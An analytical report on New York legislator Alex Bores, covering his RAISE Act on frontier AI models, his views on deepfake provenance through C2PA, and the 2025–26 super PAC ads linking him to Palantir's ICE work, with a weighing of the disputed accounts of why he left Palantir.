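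In the same interview, Bores got the unit of his own threshold wrong. He said several times that a frontier model had 10²⁶ "parameters," while Labenz spoke of operations, which is what the law counts. Parameters are the adjustable numbers stored inside a model, and operations are the calculations used to train it. A model with a trillion parameters has 10¹², so Bores's figure would describe a model a hundred trillion times larger. He most likely misspoke, since his explanation of how the thresholds fit together was otherwise careful, but the mistake is awkward for a politician whose selling point is that he knows the subject.

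Bores told Labenz, "I don't claim to be the foremost safety researcher," and said the bill deferred to people who did that work every day. Companies would write their own safety plans, and an outside auditor would check whether they followed them. He compared this to SOC 2, a type of security audit that large technology companies already require of their suppliers. Someone who had sold software to large organizations would be likely to think of SOC 2, though an official could learn about it without a computer science degree.

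### The industry's objections

Two groups of opponents wrote to legislators about the bill. R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates* was signed by trade associations such as NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress and warns about the state's position in technology. The AI Alliance (2025), which represents developers and academics who favor open-source AI, objected more specifically in a letter of June 10, 2025. In its summary of the letter, it said the bill relied on "outdated metrics like FLOPs," meaning counts of training operations, and made developers liable for later uses of their models that they could not control.

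The complaint about control has merit. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and cut off a customer, but once it publishes the model for anyone to download, other people can remove the safeguards. Bores told Labenz that the bill treated open and closed models alike and left each company to judge its own risks. Labenz answered that equal treatment would still burden open developers more, because they have fewer ways to reduce those risks. Bores did not really dispute this. He argued that almost everyone believes some capabilities, such as detailed help with a bioweapon, are too dangerous to publish, and said he would change the law if it began to shut down open-source development.

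The final amendments partly addressed the critics' concerns by dropping the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, the provision that most threatened open developers. They still use the operations count to define a frontier model. The final law doesn't include the whistleblower protections, which Bores had described to Labenz as "extremely core to the bill."

Bores defended the bill to the public in simpler terms. *RAISE Act will protect New Yorkers from unchecked AI* (Bores and Spence, 2025), an opinion article he wrote with Wayne Spence, presented it as "commonsense rules" and opened with public employees' duty to keep people safe. He also said that complying would require "one extra full-time employee" at a company like Google or Meta, according to *Ex-Palantir turned politician Alex Bores says AI deepfakes are a ‘solvable problem’* (Smith, 2025), an article for Fortune. This is his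 own estimate, and it is more plausible for a company that already writes safety plans than for one that would have to start.

### Deepfakes and proof of origin

Smith's article was mainly about deepfakes, which are realistic images, audio or video made or altered with AI. Bores called deepfakes "a solvable problem" on Bloomberg's Odd Lots podcast in December 2025. He thought it was a mistake to train people to spot visual flaws in fakes. He wanted genuine recordings to carry proof of where they came from, using C2PA, a free standard named after the industry group that develops it, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity.

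The method works roughly as follows:

1. When a camera takes a picture, its software calculates a hash, a short code that acts as a fingerprint of the file. Changing a single pixel produces a different hash.
2. The software attaches a record of the file's origin, for example a particular make of camera or an AI image generator. It signs the record and the hash with a private key, a secret number that outsiders cannot feasibly guess.
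3. An editing program that supports the standard adds its own signed entry describing each change.
4. The viewer's software recalculates the hash and checks the signature with a matching public key. If someone has altered the file without adding an entry, the check fails.
5. A digital certificate connects the key to a known company, so the viewer can tell who vouches for the record.

Bores compared this to HTTPS, which lets a browser confirm that it has reached a bank's real website. In the 1990s many people doubted that anyone would trust the internet with their money, and certificates helped change that. He wanted signed media to become so common that people would be suspicious of an unsigned image, as they would be of a banking site without a secure connection.

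The weak point is getting to that stage. Bores himself said that creators have to attach the credentials and that this must become "the default option." Platformer's *Inside OpenAI's new plan for fighting deepfakes* pointed out that most media on social platforms probably comes from tools that don't add credentials, and that taking a screenshot of an AI-generated image removes them. A fake without credentials would stand out if nearly every genuine photo had them, but most genuine photos don't, so viewers can infer almost nothing from their absence.

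HTTPS also had help that C2PA lacks. flyingpenguin's *Cryptographic Provenance of C2PA Ain’t Gonna Stop Deepfakes*, a security blogger's reply to Bores, notes that browsers enforce the check automatically and that the payment card industry forced companies to adopt secure connections. A social platform that blocked every unsigned picture would shut out most of its users. If it only labeled them, the blogger argues, established media would look trustworthy and everyone else would look suspect.

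Even photos and videos with valid signatures can mislead. Someone can put a false caption on an authentic video, cut it deceptively, or display a fake on a screen and photograph it with a camera that signs its pictures. Hyperdimensional's *Deepfakes and the Art of the Possible* is more favorable to signatures but also says they are "not a silver bullet," because fakes would still spread and people would gradually come to assume that anything unverified was AI-generated.

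Proof of origin does not address the harm to some victims. A fake sexual image of a schoolgirl can hurt her even if every viewer knows it is fake. Bores made this point himself and said that laws against such images were still necessary. "Solvable" therefore describes the problem of proving that a genuine recording is genuine much better than it describes deepfakes as a whole. As a lawmaker, Bores was more cautious than the word suggests. His bill encouraged the use of standards like C2PA, and he told Labenz he was surprised to meet resistance to "the thing we develop," as he paraphrased the industry.

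### The campaign for Congress

Bores announced his run for Congress in October 2025. His launch video opened with footage from a baby monitor, and he said his infant son was a large part of why he was running. He also cited the speed of technological change and Donald Trump's closeness to tech executives. He used his computer science degree to set himself apart from his rivals, telling The Cornell Daily Sun that almost all of them were either new to politics or had risen through it as staff members.

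On November 17, Leading the Future announced it would spend millions of dollars to defeat Bores. Its leaders, Moffatt and Vlasto, told CNBC that the RAISE Act was an example of "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws" that would help China win the AI race. Newsio's *Here’s what’s in the RAISE Act* (2025) reproduces the CNBC story. Bores told WIRED the same month that the donors feared him because he understood AI. In his essay the following June, he wrote of them, "They don't want someone who understands their business regulating their business."

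Bores gave Saltonstall a different and more convincing explanation. He said the donors were after him because he had been "effective at actually getting a bill passed," not because he had the most anti-AI ideas. The timing supports this. When the group announced its campaign, Hochul had not yet decided whether to sign the RAISE Act, and Bores believed the first ads were meant to persuade her not to. Lasher had co-sponsored the bill, but the group targeted Bores, the lead sponsor. A lead sponsor with a law degree instead of a computer science degree would have posed much the same problem for the industry.

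"Uninformed" is a poor description of the bill, since Bores wrote it after consulting the labs for months and could explain its distillation clause from memory. Labenz, who describes himself as a longtime opponent of premature regulation, called Bores "perhaps the tech savviest and friendliest legislator the industry could hope for." But Bores's knowledge did not make him right, and the AI Alliance's members, who know at least as much about the technology, opposed the bill. Labenz noted that even winners of the Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science, disagree about whether AI will bring utopia or human extinction. Technical training helped Bores find a loophole in a rule about computing power, but it could not settle how much risk the public should accept or whether a state should act before Congress does.

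The degree probably helped him more with voters. Bores told Labenz that AI would not rank near the top of his constituents' concerns in a poll. But when he mentioned his background in conversation, he said, people were usually relieved that someone in government was thinking about AI, and then told him, "I'm terrified."

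## The ads linking Bores to ICE, December 2025 to February 2026

Bores was the first candidate Leading the Future set out to defeat. When the group announced this on November 17, 2025, its leaders accused him of pushing "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would "handcuff" the United States in AI, according to Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat in opening shot* (2025), a copy of CNBC's report. Bores, who was speaking at a workshop on AI and journalism in Washington that day, said he appreciated how open the group was about its motive and that he simply forwarded its statements to his constituents.

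*The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning*, a Politico article (Scola, 2026), reports that Bores expected the ads to attack him on a more prominent issue than AI, since polls showed that the public favored rules for AI. "I'm sure they won't come after me on AI," he said, "because they're in the wrong." The first ad did attack him on AI, but the second did not.

### The December ad

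The first ad was about the RAISE Act. Think Big, the network's Democratic affiliate, spent nearly $120,000 airing it in December, according to City & State, while Hochul was deciding what to do with the bill. The 42-second spot showed a grim picture of Bores against the state capitol, with ominous music. It warned of "a chaotic patchwork of state rules" and said the bill would stifle new technology and drive jobs out of New York without protecting anyone.

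The ad also tied Bores to effective altruism, a movement that uses data to decide how charity can do the most good. Some of its members believe that uncontrolled AI threatens humanity's survival. The ad showed a New York Times story about a fundraiser for Hochul that Bores had co-hosted and some effective altruists had attended. It then showed Sam Bankman-Fried in an orange jumpsuit. Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency executive, was a major funder of the movement before he was convicted of fraud. The ad asked whether these two were "really who should be shaping AI safety for our kids." Vlasto told Scola that the ad aimed to present Bores as an "outlier" from a "doomer" ecosystem.

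The ad connected Bores to Bankman-Fried only through a movement with many other members and a party for the governor. The claim about his supporters had more substance. In the last quarter of 2025, donors affiliated with AI safety groups gave him around $420,000. But employees of the major AI labs gave him another $364,000 in the same three months, and that much money from inside the industry suggests he was not on the fringe of the debate.

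### The January ad

About six weeks later, Think Big released a 30-second ad about Palantir and ICE. The narrator said Bores "made hundreds of thousands of dollars building and selling the tech for ICE" and accused him of "powering their deportations while making bank." The ad briefly showed an image of his LinkedIn page. The narrator also said Bores was "running from his past, while ICE is in our communities," and ended, "ICE is powered by Bores' tech. Manhattan is smarter than that."

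Think Big's first recorded spending on this ad was $326,000 for television and digital placements, nearly three times what it had spent on the first ad. By mid-February the network had spent $1.1 million against Bores according to Bloomberg Government, or about $1.3 million according to Scola, citing FEC filings.

According to Bores's campaign, Think Big bought the airtime late on a Friday, which would have been January 23. ICE raids and the killing of Renee Good by ICE agents in Minneapolis were then leading the news. By Monday, federal agents had killed two people in the city, and Lasher had traveled there to join the protests. Cox (2026) had reported for 404 Media on January 15 that ICE was using a Palantir app called ELITE to find neighborhoods to raid. Palantir defended its work for the agency after the second victim, Alex Pretti, died, according to The A.V. Club's *Palantir employees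 are starting to ask*.

Vlasto gave Scola a tactical reason for the network's focus on immigration. "In a Democratic primary, that's going to be a potent issue," he said, adding that when the group enters a race it runs "the campaign that's most effective."

Adam Billen of Encode AI, an advocacy group that favors AI regulation, thought the network used the first ad to tell politicians what had angered it and the second to show them what it would do about it. In his view, the real aim was "to scare other legislators into submission." Monique Priestley, a Vermont legislator, belongs to a group of about 20 state lawmakers across the country who work on technology and keep in touch. She told Scola that they were watching the race and that it was "terrifying," but that the pressure had made them more willing to help each other.

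Arc of Justice, a civil rights nonprofit, had already made this criticism earlier in January, objecting to sending to Washington people whose careers were "deeply embedded in the very machinery that sustains" ICE. Its president, Kirsten John Foy, did not answer when City & State asked whether he was working with another candidate or a PAC. Cass, replying for the campaign, addressed Bores's current position rather than his career, saying that Bores wanted to abolish ICE and strongly opposed mass deportation. In the neighboring district, another super PAC was running social media ads against Brad Lander, the former city comptroller, for keeping the city invested in "ICE-linked Palantir."

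Foy's version is harder to rebut than Think Big's because Bores did hold a senior job at a company that supplied ICE, and Foy did not say what Bores had built there. Think Big's ad made specific claims about his pay, his work and his technology.

### What he earned

The amount is almost certainly right. Bores has not published his pay, but he worked at Palantir for four years and four months, and an average of about $46,000 a year would have totaled $200,000. A data scientist who rose to help run part of a technology company's business very likely earned more than that.

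The problem is in the second half of the sentence, where the narrator says Bores earned the money by building and selling technology for ICE. Bores says all his projects were for other agencies. Think Big could reply that ICE's payments went to the company that paid his salary, but few viewers would have understood the line that way. That was also true of everyone else at Palantir at the time, including the employees who signed the 2018 letter about the ICE work.

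Bores has responded to this charge by pointing to the money he gave up by leaving. In January his campaign mentioned stock options. In a February statement to Wright, he said he had chosen principle over "my career and millions of dollars." He did not say how he calculated the "millions," and the pay he gave up does not change what he had already been paid.

### Building and selling technology for ICE

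Think Big's best evidence is Bores's job at Palantir. He was one of a few people leading the company's work for the federal government, and Fortune (2025) describes him as its former "federal-civilian business lead." On its face, that title covers ICE, which is part of the Department of Homeland Security, a civilian department. Bores's explanation that he worked on the "federal civilian side" therefore separates him less clearly from ICE than from the military.

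The dates of the contract favor Bores. ICE chose Palantir before he joined the company and renewed the deal after he left, so he cannot have sold the original contract. He could in principle have helped with additions to it or early talks about renewal. He says he never worked on the ICE project and never had clearance for it, and no former colleague or document has publicly contradicted him.

The LinkedIn page in the ad is evidence of Bores's employer and job title, but it does not connect him to a project for ICE. Without more evidence, the claim that he personally built or sold the agency's technology is unsupported, though the evidence against it comes mostly from Bores and his campaign.

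### Powering deportations

This claim is much stronger against Palantir than against Bores. While he worked there, ICE used the company's case management system to find and arrest relatives of children who had crossed the border alone. An ad saying that Palantir's software helped ICE make immigration arrests while Bores worked there would have been accurate.

Bores says that in early 2017 he refused to add civil immigration cases to the Justice Department project he led. This is the only episode in the public record that bears on his own role in immigration enforcement. Nobody outside his campaign has confirmed it, but Think Big offered no example of him helping with a deportation.

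The ad also conflated Bores's time at Palantir with the company's later work for ICE. A Manhattan voter who heard about ICE and deportations in January 2026 would have thought of the raids on the news. The tools that made Palantir notorious that winter came years after Bores left. After Trump returned to office, ICE paid the company tens of millions of dollars to modify a database and search tool for "complete target analysis of known populations," according to 404 Media's *ICE Just Paid Palantir Tens of Millions*. Immigration OS also dates from Trump's second term.

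### "Bores' tech"

The narrator's last and most specific claim is in the present tense, so it is literally true only if ICE now runs on something Bores designed. The only known candidate is the patented document search system, which his campaign says Palantir did not use for ICE.

The campaign cannot fully prove that, and Bores would not necessarily know what Palantir did with the system after he left. Still, being unable to rule something out is a weak basis for telling voters it happened. Even if some of the patented method did reach ICE's software, "powered by" would greatly exaggerate one inventor's contribution to one component.

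Klein played the ad on The Ezra Klein Show and told listeners that Bores did work for Palantir but that the rest was "not what you might call true," according to the show's transcript. This is slightly too generous to Bores. The sum of money is very likely correct, and so is the suggestion that Palantir helped ICE with immigration enforcement while he worked there. But the ad lacked evidence that Bores did any of that work.

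### The case for shared responsibility

A fairer critic could drop the claim about "Bores' tech" and argue that a leader of Palantir's federal business shares responsibility for what the federal government did with its software. Palantir sold many customers versions of the same platform. *Reflections on Palantir*, an essay by a former employee, describes two types of engineers, those who worked with customers and those who developed the core product. If a problem at the Justice Department led to a better core product, ICE could benefit even if no one from the Justice Department project worked on ICE's contract. Salespeople can also cite a successful project at one agency when pitching to another.

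His seniority makes the argument stronger. Scola writes that Bores helped lead strategic partnerships with the federal government for nearly a year and a half before he left, while East Side Feed says he held the job for his last two years. Either way, he started it in 2017, the year news of the deportation division's access came out. By his own account, he had already turned down immigration work at the Justice Department, so he understood that the government wanted the software for such work and that a contract could prevent that use. He still spent at least another year helping the company grow its government business.

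This is a serious argument, and Bores's lack of clearance for the ICE project does not refute it. A person can contribute to a company's harmful work without seeing the details, particularly if their job is to win the company more business. But responsibility also depends on how much control a person had and what they contributed. There is no evidence that Bores had any say over the ICE contract, and his known projects dealt with bank fraud, opioids, epidemics and hospitals. It is unknown whether the core product gained anything from those projects, or how much. The patent suggests that he contributed something to Palantir's technology beyond a single customer's setup, but not that ICE used it.

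It is reasonable to hold Bores partly responsible for staying at Palantir and helping to lead a business whose software ICE was using against immigrants. A voter could fairly complain that he should have left in 2017. That complaint applies more strongly to the people who owned the company and set its policy, including its founders. This is awkward for the network because Lonsdale, one of those founders, helped fund it.

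### The cease-and-desist letter

Over the weekend after the ad appeared, Bores's campaign sent cease-and-desist letters to Think Big and to the television stations running it. In its letter to Think Big, the campaign alleged "false and defamatory statements" and denied that Bores had ever "enabled, worked for, or profited from supporting ICE." It also complained that Think Big had placed the order too late on Friday for stations to pull the ad before Monday. Lupe Todd-Medina, a Democratic strategist, told City & State that campaigns don't send such letters over every negative ad, but generally do so when they think an ad has gone beyond gamesmanship into "actually just outright lying."

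A letter of this kind has no legal force, but it can worry a television station because the victim of a defamatory super PAC ad can sue the station as well as the sponsor. Section 315 of the US Communications Act bars broadcasters from censoring ads from a candidate's own campaign, and the Supreme Court held in 1959 that stations are therefore immune from defamation suits over what candidates say in those ads. Neither rule covers super PAC ads, so a station can refuse one, ask for evidence or stop running it.

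A candidate would still find such a suit hard to win. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* in 1964, a public official has had to prove that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The letter matters because a station that has received a detailed denial can't claim it wasn't warned. But "ICE is powered by Bores' tech" is vague enough that a station's lawyers could call it political exaggeration, and checking the more factual line about his work would have required them to investigate a seven-year-old job at a secretive company.

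Other campaigns have tried the same thing with mixed results:

- In 2020, Trump's campaign told stations that their licenses could be at risk if they kept running an ad from a Democratic super PAC. The group's chairman called the letter a big boon to his cause, according to Next TV's *Trump Campaign Tells TV Stations to Pull PAC Ad*.
- In March 2026, Andy Barr, a Republican running for the Senate in Kentucky, threatened to sue local stations over a PAC's immigration ad that his lawyer called false and defamatory. The story is in the Washington Examiner's *Andy Barr seeks to thwart 'patently false' Kentucky Senate ad* (2026).
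- A month later, Deb Haaland's campaign in New Mexico announced that Warner Brothers had agreed to stop airing an outside group's ad after receiving a letter. The announcement, Haaland for New Mexico's *Major Network Removes Attack Ad in Victory for Haaland Campaign* (2026), is the campaign's own account.

City & State could not find out whether any station planned to take down the ad about Bores, and none is known to have done so. Think Big refused to withdraw it.

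Vlasto responded by demanding that Bores "immediately disclose the complete scope of his work for Palantir." He wanted to know how long Bores had worked there, on which products, for which agencies and companies, and how much he had been paid in total. Some of this was already public. Voters could fairly ask for the rest from a candidate who advertised his technology experience, and Bores could have answered the question about pay in a sentence. Bores's campaign repeated that his work had not overlapped with the ICE contract.

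But one item on Vlasto's list undercuts the ad. Vlasto, Think Big's spokesman, asked Bores to reveal whether the products he worked on "were used in the company's relationship with ICE." Think Big was already paying for an ad telling people in Manhattan that they were. Vlasto would have had no need to ask if Think Big had evidence, and the statement he gave City & State contained none.

### Lonsdale and the charge of hypocrisy

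Each side accused the other of hypocrisy. Vlasto said that Bores had spent years "working inside the very systems he attacks." Whether that was hypocritical depends on why Bores left Palantir. The charge would be fair if he had approved of the ICE work at the time and turned against it only when he needed votes, but not if he objected then and left partly because of it.

Bores responded by criticizing the ads' funders. "The cofounder of Palantir started a Super PAC that is lying to New Yorkers," he told Fast Company, as quoted in Developments Today's *The Campaign Against a Former Employee*. In his statement to Wright, he said that the people behind the ads had profited from the ICE contract and "are now using those funds to lie."

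Vlasto responded by telling City & State that Lonsdale had given to American Mission, the Republican affiliate, and not to Think Big, which paid for the ads in Manhattan. The disclosed payments support his account. Lonsdale's company gave American Mission $250,000, and Developments Today notes that the company was the group's only listed donor apart from Leading the Future.

City & State called this a technical distinction, and it mostly was. The two affiliates have the same parent, which sent them equal sums, and they pursue the same goal in different parties' primaries. A donation to one affiliate can leave the parent with more to spend on the other, but there is no sign that Lonsdale's gift had this effect. His company's gift was also small, one-fortieth of the $10 million that American Mission received from the parent committee in December and February.

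Some of the coverage overstated Lonsdale's part. Klein named a Palantir co-founder among Leading the Future's largest donors, but the Brockmans gave 100 times as much as Lonsdale's disclosed contribution. "Started a Super PAC" also overstates his role, since he was one of several early backers of a group that two political consultants run. Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026) lists him simply as one of the donors, based on filings and press releases.

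On CNBC in November, Lonsdale complained of "crazy populists" and a patchwork of rules that "would just break all of this," and said that "we can't let that happen." He publicly shared the network's goal and gave it money, and the network then attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, which Lonsdale co-founded. Bores could fairly call that hypocrisy, but his charge would have been easier to defend if he had said that Lonsdale helped fund the network, without implying that Lonsdale had started it.

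CNN published Wright's story on February 11 and later corrected it to say that Palantir's current executives were not among Leading the Future's donors, although some had given to other political causes. The story reports that Karp and Thiel each gave hundreds of thousands of dollars in 2025 to committees aligned with Republican leaders in Congress. The correction matters because it is easy to confuse a Palantir co-founder with the company, and the donor records do not support the idea that Palantir was paying to punish a former employee.

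Bores's allies ran their own ads about the donors. Days after news of Anthropic's gift to Public First Action, a super PAC affiliated with the group released an ad that began, "Right-wing billionaires think they can buy this congressional seat." It said they were targeting Bores because he was "the only one who's stood up to them before." That was unfair to Lasher, who had co-sponsored the same AI bill.

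The funders' interests in Palantir affect how much viewers should trust an ad that offers so little evidence, though they don't settle whether its claims about Bores were true. A former Palantir employee told Fast Company that "people (like me!) who watch this ad wouldn't suspect" that investors with interests in Palantir were helping to fund it, as quoted in Common Dreams' *'What Oligarchy Looks Like'*. Federal rules require a super PAC to identify itself in its ads but not to name its donors there, and few viewers would know who was behind the name "Think Big".

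### Palantir's employees

Fast Company interviewed two current and three former Palantir employees, all of whom considered the campaign against Bores opportunistic. Briefly's *A Palantir cofounder is backing a group attacking Alex Bores*, which excerpts the Fast Company article, reports that some thought the ads misrepresented his record, while others said Palantir's approach to ICE had changed since he left. Several believed the ads had less to do with immigration than with politics inside the tech industry.

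Five people are a small sample of Palantir's staff, and it is unclear from the published extracts whether any of them had worked with Bores. Their opinion of the super PAC's motives adds little to what Vlasto had said openly. They were better placed to judge how Palantir's work for ICE had changed, and the contracts support them. Staff were using a Slack channel to share the ads they had received, according to Developments Today, and had spent weeks pressing management about ICE. Karp addressed the subject in a prerecorded video.

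At the start of February, Leading the Future released another ad on social media, about donations to Bores from Palantir employees. He had disclosed the first of these himself in October, the $15,200 from his first day, when an X user asked about it. He added that he could not easily count gifts from former employees.

The total given to Bores later grew to $32,650, according to Transformer's *Palantir* page, a tally of employee donations from early 2026. It lists 24 contributions from 20 people. Two of them, a software developer and someone in business development, gave $7,000 each. Most of the others described themselves as engineers, product managers or "deployment strategists," the company's term for staff who work with customers. The list doesn't include Karp, Thiel or Lonsdale.

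Leading the Future had picked a subject that was already embarrassing other Democrats. In Illinois, Lieutenant Governor Juliana Stratton criticized her rival for a Senate seat, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, for accepting slightly more than $29,000 from Palantir's chief technology officer since 2015. Krishnamoorthi said he had passed the money on to migrant rights groups. Wright reports that Senator John Hickenlooper and Representative Jason Crow of Colorado, where Palantir has its headquarters, promised in February to give away tens of thousands of dollars to offset years of donations from the company's employees.

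The gifts to Bores are weak evidence about his record. Former colleagues may have donated because they liked him, agreed with him about AI or shared his objections to the ICE contract, and the amounts do not show which. The gifts do show that he had not broken with everyone at the company. He was on worse terms with its executives, and on February 13 Bloomberg published a report that challenged his account of why he had left.

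## The dispute over why he left Palantir, February to April 2026

Bores answered the January ad by saying he had quit Palantir over its work for ICE. On February 13, three weeks after the ad appeared, Bloomberg Government published a story by Laura Nahmias that questioned whether that was why he left. The story opened with his account of resigning on moral grounds, which it called "a key part" of his message. The headline was about a complaint that he had made sexual comments.

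Bores gave his fullest public answer on April 21, when Klein raised the story on The Ezra Klein Show. Klein said Nahmias had reported that Palantir's human resources department warned Bores about sexually explicit comments to a co-worker shortly before he left. Klein thought the interval was five days. Nahmias had also reported that Bores gave different reasons for leaving in his exit interview, saying that he was burned out and that the job involved too much travel.

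### The complaint

Klein asked whether there had been a sexual harassment claim against Bores at Palantir and whether that was why he left. "No and no," Bores replied. He then confirmed that someone had gone to human resources about a story he told.

By Bores's account, the marketing department of a company that made tissues had given a presentation on how people use them. He later retold an example from it as an odd thing that had happened to him at work, and someone who disliked the retelling reported it. He said human resources spoke with him once, he explained what had happened, and they immediately dropped the matter.

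Klein asked Bores to confirm that the complaint was about something he had said, not something he had done to a colleague. Bores confirmed this and said the Bloomberg article covered it, so the two sides do not seem to disagree on this point. His first "no" is also defensible, because under US federal law harassment generally has to be severe or frequent enough to make a workplace hostile, and one story rarely is. But a listener who heard only "No and no" could have concluded that nobody had complained.

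The accounts differ on how Palantir responded. Klein described a warning, while Bores said the company did not discipline him and that there was "no file, no letter." Both accounts might be compatible with a warning, since a manager may consider it a warning to tell an employee not to repeat a story, while the employee remembers only a conversation. Whether a letter or file existed doesn't depend on interpretation, but neither side has published one or shown that there was none.

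Even if Palantir did warn Bores, the timing makes it unlikely that he left because of the complaint. Bores told Klein that the complaint came after he had begun his long job search, and he had his next job, at Merlon, lined up before he left. Few people could find a job running a company's commercial division in five days. Employees in the United States also usually give two weeks' notice. If Bores did, and Klein was right that he left five days after human resources spoke to him, he had already resigned before that conversation.

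Nobody has reported the date he gave notice. Merlon has since gone out of business, so its hiring records may be hard to find, but an old email with the job offer would settle most of the question.

Bores also told Klein that Palantir emailed and called him a year after he left, "begging me to come back." He argued that it probably would not have done so if the complaint had been serious. That inference is reasonable if Palantir did contact him, though a recruiter might not have checked with human resources first. The outreach is not evidence that he left over ICE, since Palantir could have wanted him back whatever his reason for leaving.

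### The exit interview

The exit interview is a more serious problem for Bores. His long job search is good evidence that he did not leave because of the complaint, but a burned-out employee would have looked for another job too.

The reported reasons are also plausible. Bores told Saltonstall that he had lived in the district almost his entire life. By the end of his time at Palantir, he was helping to lead its work for federal agencies, most of which have their headquarters in Washington. A New Yorker in that job probably traveled a lot.

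Bores did not deny to Klein that he had mentioned burnout or travel, but he questioned the evidence. He said he had asked to see the notes of the interview, and that the reporter, Nahmias, told him she did not have them and that Palantir executives had described them to her. If his account is accurate, the claim rests on what people at the company said about a seven-year-old document that Bores had never seen. Klein also thought the story had clearly come from inside Palantir, but he did not identify a source or quote a statement from the company.

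Bores then said, "I know what I had said before and during," and added that he had brought up the ICE work many times. "During" seems to mean during the exit interview. If so, he and the executives may disagree about whether he raised ICE there, but it is unclear from Klein's summary whether the notes mention ICE. Bores could have complained about both the travel and the contract, and the note-taker could have recorded only the travel.

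Exit interviews are weak evidence of why people leave. Departing employees usually want a good reference and have little to gain from an argument, so "too much travel" is a convenient reason to give. But Bores seems to have had less need to be tactful than most people. He says he had already objected openly to the ICE work, and his campaign says he refused to sign a nondisclosure agreement when he left.

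### Witnesses and motives

Bores told Klein that "multiple current Palantir employees" had confirmed in the press that they heard him speak up about ICE, but he did not name them. Their accounts could show that he held his view of ICE before he had a political reason to express it.

Fast Company's *A Palantir cofounder is backing a group attacking Alex Bores* includes employees' criticism of the ads, but a colleague could think the ads misrepresented Bores's record without ever having heard him object to the ICE contract.

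Witnesses understandably prefer to stay anonymous. Palantir asks most departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, and many keep their stock, according to WGBH's *Former Palantir workers condemn company's work with Trump administration* (2025). The story was about a public letter from only about a dozen former employees, which WGBH still considered significant. The lack of a named colleague who supports Bores therefore counts only slightly against him.

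The same practice makes one part of his story more believable. Giving up stock options, as his campaign says he did, shows little about his motive, because an employee who resigned out of tiredness would have given them up too. Refusing the nondisclosure agreement is better evidence, because someone who expected to criticize the company would have had a reason to refuse, while someone who only wanted to travel less would have had no obvious one. But only the campaign has said that he refused, and the agreement's terms are not public.

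Bores also gave the ICE explanation in 2022, before the RAISE Act and the super PAC's opposition to him, so he did not invent it in response to the January ad. But he was running in a Democratic primary in 2022, and his work at Palantir was an issue in that race, so he had a reason to give the explanation then too. No statement of his motive from 2019 is public, apart from the disputed account of the exit interview.

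Bores attributed the Bloomberg story to Palantir executives who resented his criticism of the company and his push for AI regulation. Their motive to embarrass him is a good reason to want to see the notes, but it doesn't mean the notes were described inaccurately.

Bores went further when he told Klein, immediately after mentioning the super PAC Leading the Future, that the story was "just another desperate hit by them." This blurred the difference between the super PAC and Palantir's executives. No evidence has emerged that the super PAC was involved in the story.

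### More than one reason

The two accounts are mostly compatible. An employee may dislike a contract, be tired of traveling and wait for a good offer before resigning. Distrusting a company can also make long trips for it harder to bear. Bores's job search and reported comments about burnout don't rule out a real objection to the ICE work.

How much conflict remains depends on which version of his claim is used. In January, City & State summarized his earlier interviews as making the ICE contract "a major driver" of his decision, which leaves room for burnout, travel and a better job as other reasons. He was more categorical on TechCrunch's Equity podcast, saying, "I quit Palantir specifically over its work with ICE in 2019," as quoted in AIChief's *AI giants spend millions to derail ex tech exec's Congress bid*. If he told Palantir that he was leaving because he was burned out, "specifically"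 overstates the contract's role.

The evidence supports the more modest version, but nothing public can establish that Bores would have stayed if Palantir had agreed to limit ICE's use of its software. Only Bores could know that, and after seven years he may not be certain.

### Why the reason mattered

The Bloomberg story mattered because Bores was asking voters to see his years at Palantir as evidence that he understood technology companies, and his resignation as evidence that he would stand up to them. If he had left mainly because he was tired, he would still have had the experience, but his resignation would have been much weaker evidence that he would stand up to the companies. The story did not make the January ad more accurate, because whether Bores built technology for ICE does not depend on why he resigned.

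Immigration made the question more sensitive. Bores had called for the impeachment of Kristi Noem, the secretary of homeland security, and said she bore responsibility for the killing of Renee Good by an ICE agent in Minneapolis. Noem had suggested that his comments encouraged violence. Two weeks after the Bloomberg story, Bores told Saltonstall that the country should "abolish, dismantle, and prosecute ICE." City & State had warned in January that his old job could make it harder to present himself as the candidate most opposed to the agency, and his best answer was that he had quit in protest.

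Readers argued about the same point in the comments on Saltonstall's interview. One wrote that they would not vote for a Palantir employee but would vote for "someone who walked away from that kind of paycheck" to regulate the industry. Another commented that Bores had chosen to work there and that Palantir had not changed its mission before he left. A few comments on a neighborhood site don't show how the district felt, but the first reader's support depended on why Bores had resigned.

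The exit interview could have been useful to Leading the Future, whose mailings called Bores an "expert in hypocrisy." The list of facts about Palantir that Vlasto had demanded in January, as City & State reported it, did not include Bores's reason for leaving. No ad or rival candidate is known to have used the complaint or the exit interview afterward, but voters received many text messages and mailers, which are harder to track than television ads.

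Some local interviewers did not bring it up either. Saltonstall attributed the reason for leaving to Bores and did not ask him about the complaint. On May 7, The New York Editorial Board asked him whether Palantir was good for America, what he had hoped to achieve there and whether he would cut its federal contracts, but not why he had left. Panelist Nicole Gelinas said she was getting several texts a day and a flyer most days about "what a terrible person you are." Bores, who lived in the district, said he got them too.

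In June, seven years after Bores left Palantir, an Associated Press headline still identified him by his job there. Izaguirre's (2026) report on a candidates' debate was titled *A Kennedy, Kellyanne Conway's ex-husband and a former Palantir data scientist debated*.

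## The two sides' messages before the vote, March to June 2026

By spring 2026, Bores was presenting the ads against him as a reason to vote for him. *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, a post on an effective altruism forum, quotes his campaign calling Leading the Future's effort "one of the most politically inept advertising campaigns in recent memory." The campaign wrote that the group had succeeded in making an example of him, but "not in the way they intended."

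Bores made the argument at greater length in his June 16 essay for The Nation, a week before the vote. He wrote that the industry did not want to face an official "who has already beaten them once, who understands their playbook," and that Leading the Future's spending was "in its way, a credential." He also recalled Franklin Roosevelt telling a crowd at Madison Square Garden in 1936 that he welcomed his wealthy opponents' hatred.

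In the essay, Bores mentioned his computer science degree and his years in the tech industry, but he named Palantir only as the company Lonsdale co-founded. He did not say that he had spent about half of those years there.

The spending shows that some very wealthy people considered Bores a threat, but not that they feared his knowledge of their business. Fairshake, the crypto network, had spent heavily against Katie Porter, a former law professor. The $10 million Bores cited in his essay was a pledge. Leading the Future had spent $7.6 million against him so far, according to an Associated Press report that Newsday (2026) carried the next day, while groups partly funded by Anthropic had spent more than $10 million supporting him. Bores wrote in the essay that "the only answer to organized money is organized people," but did not mention that support.

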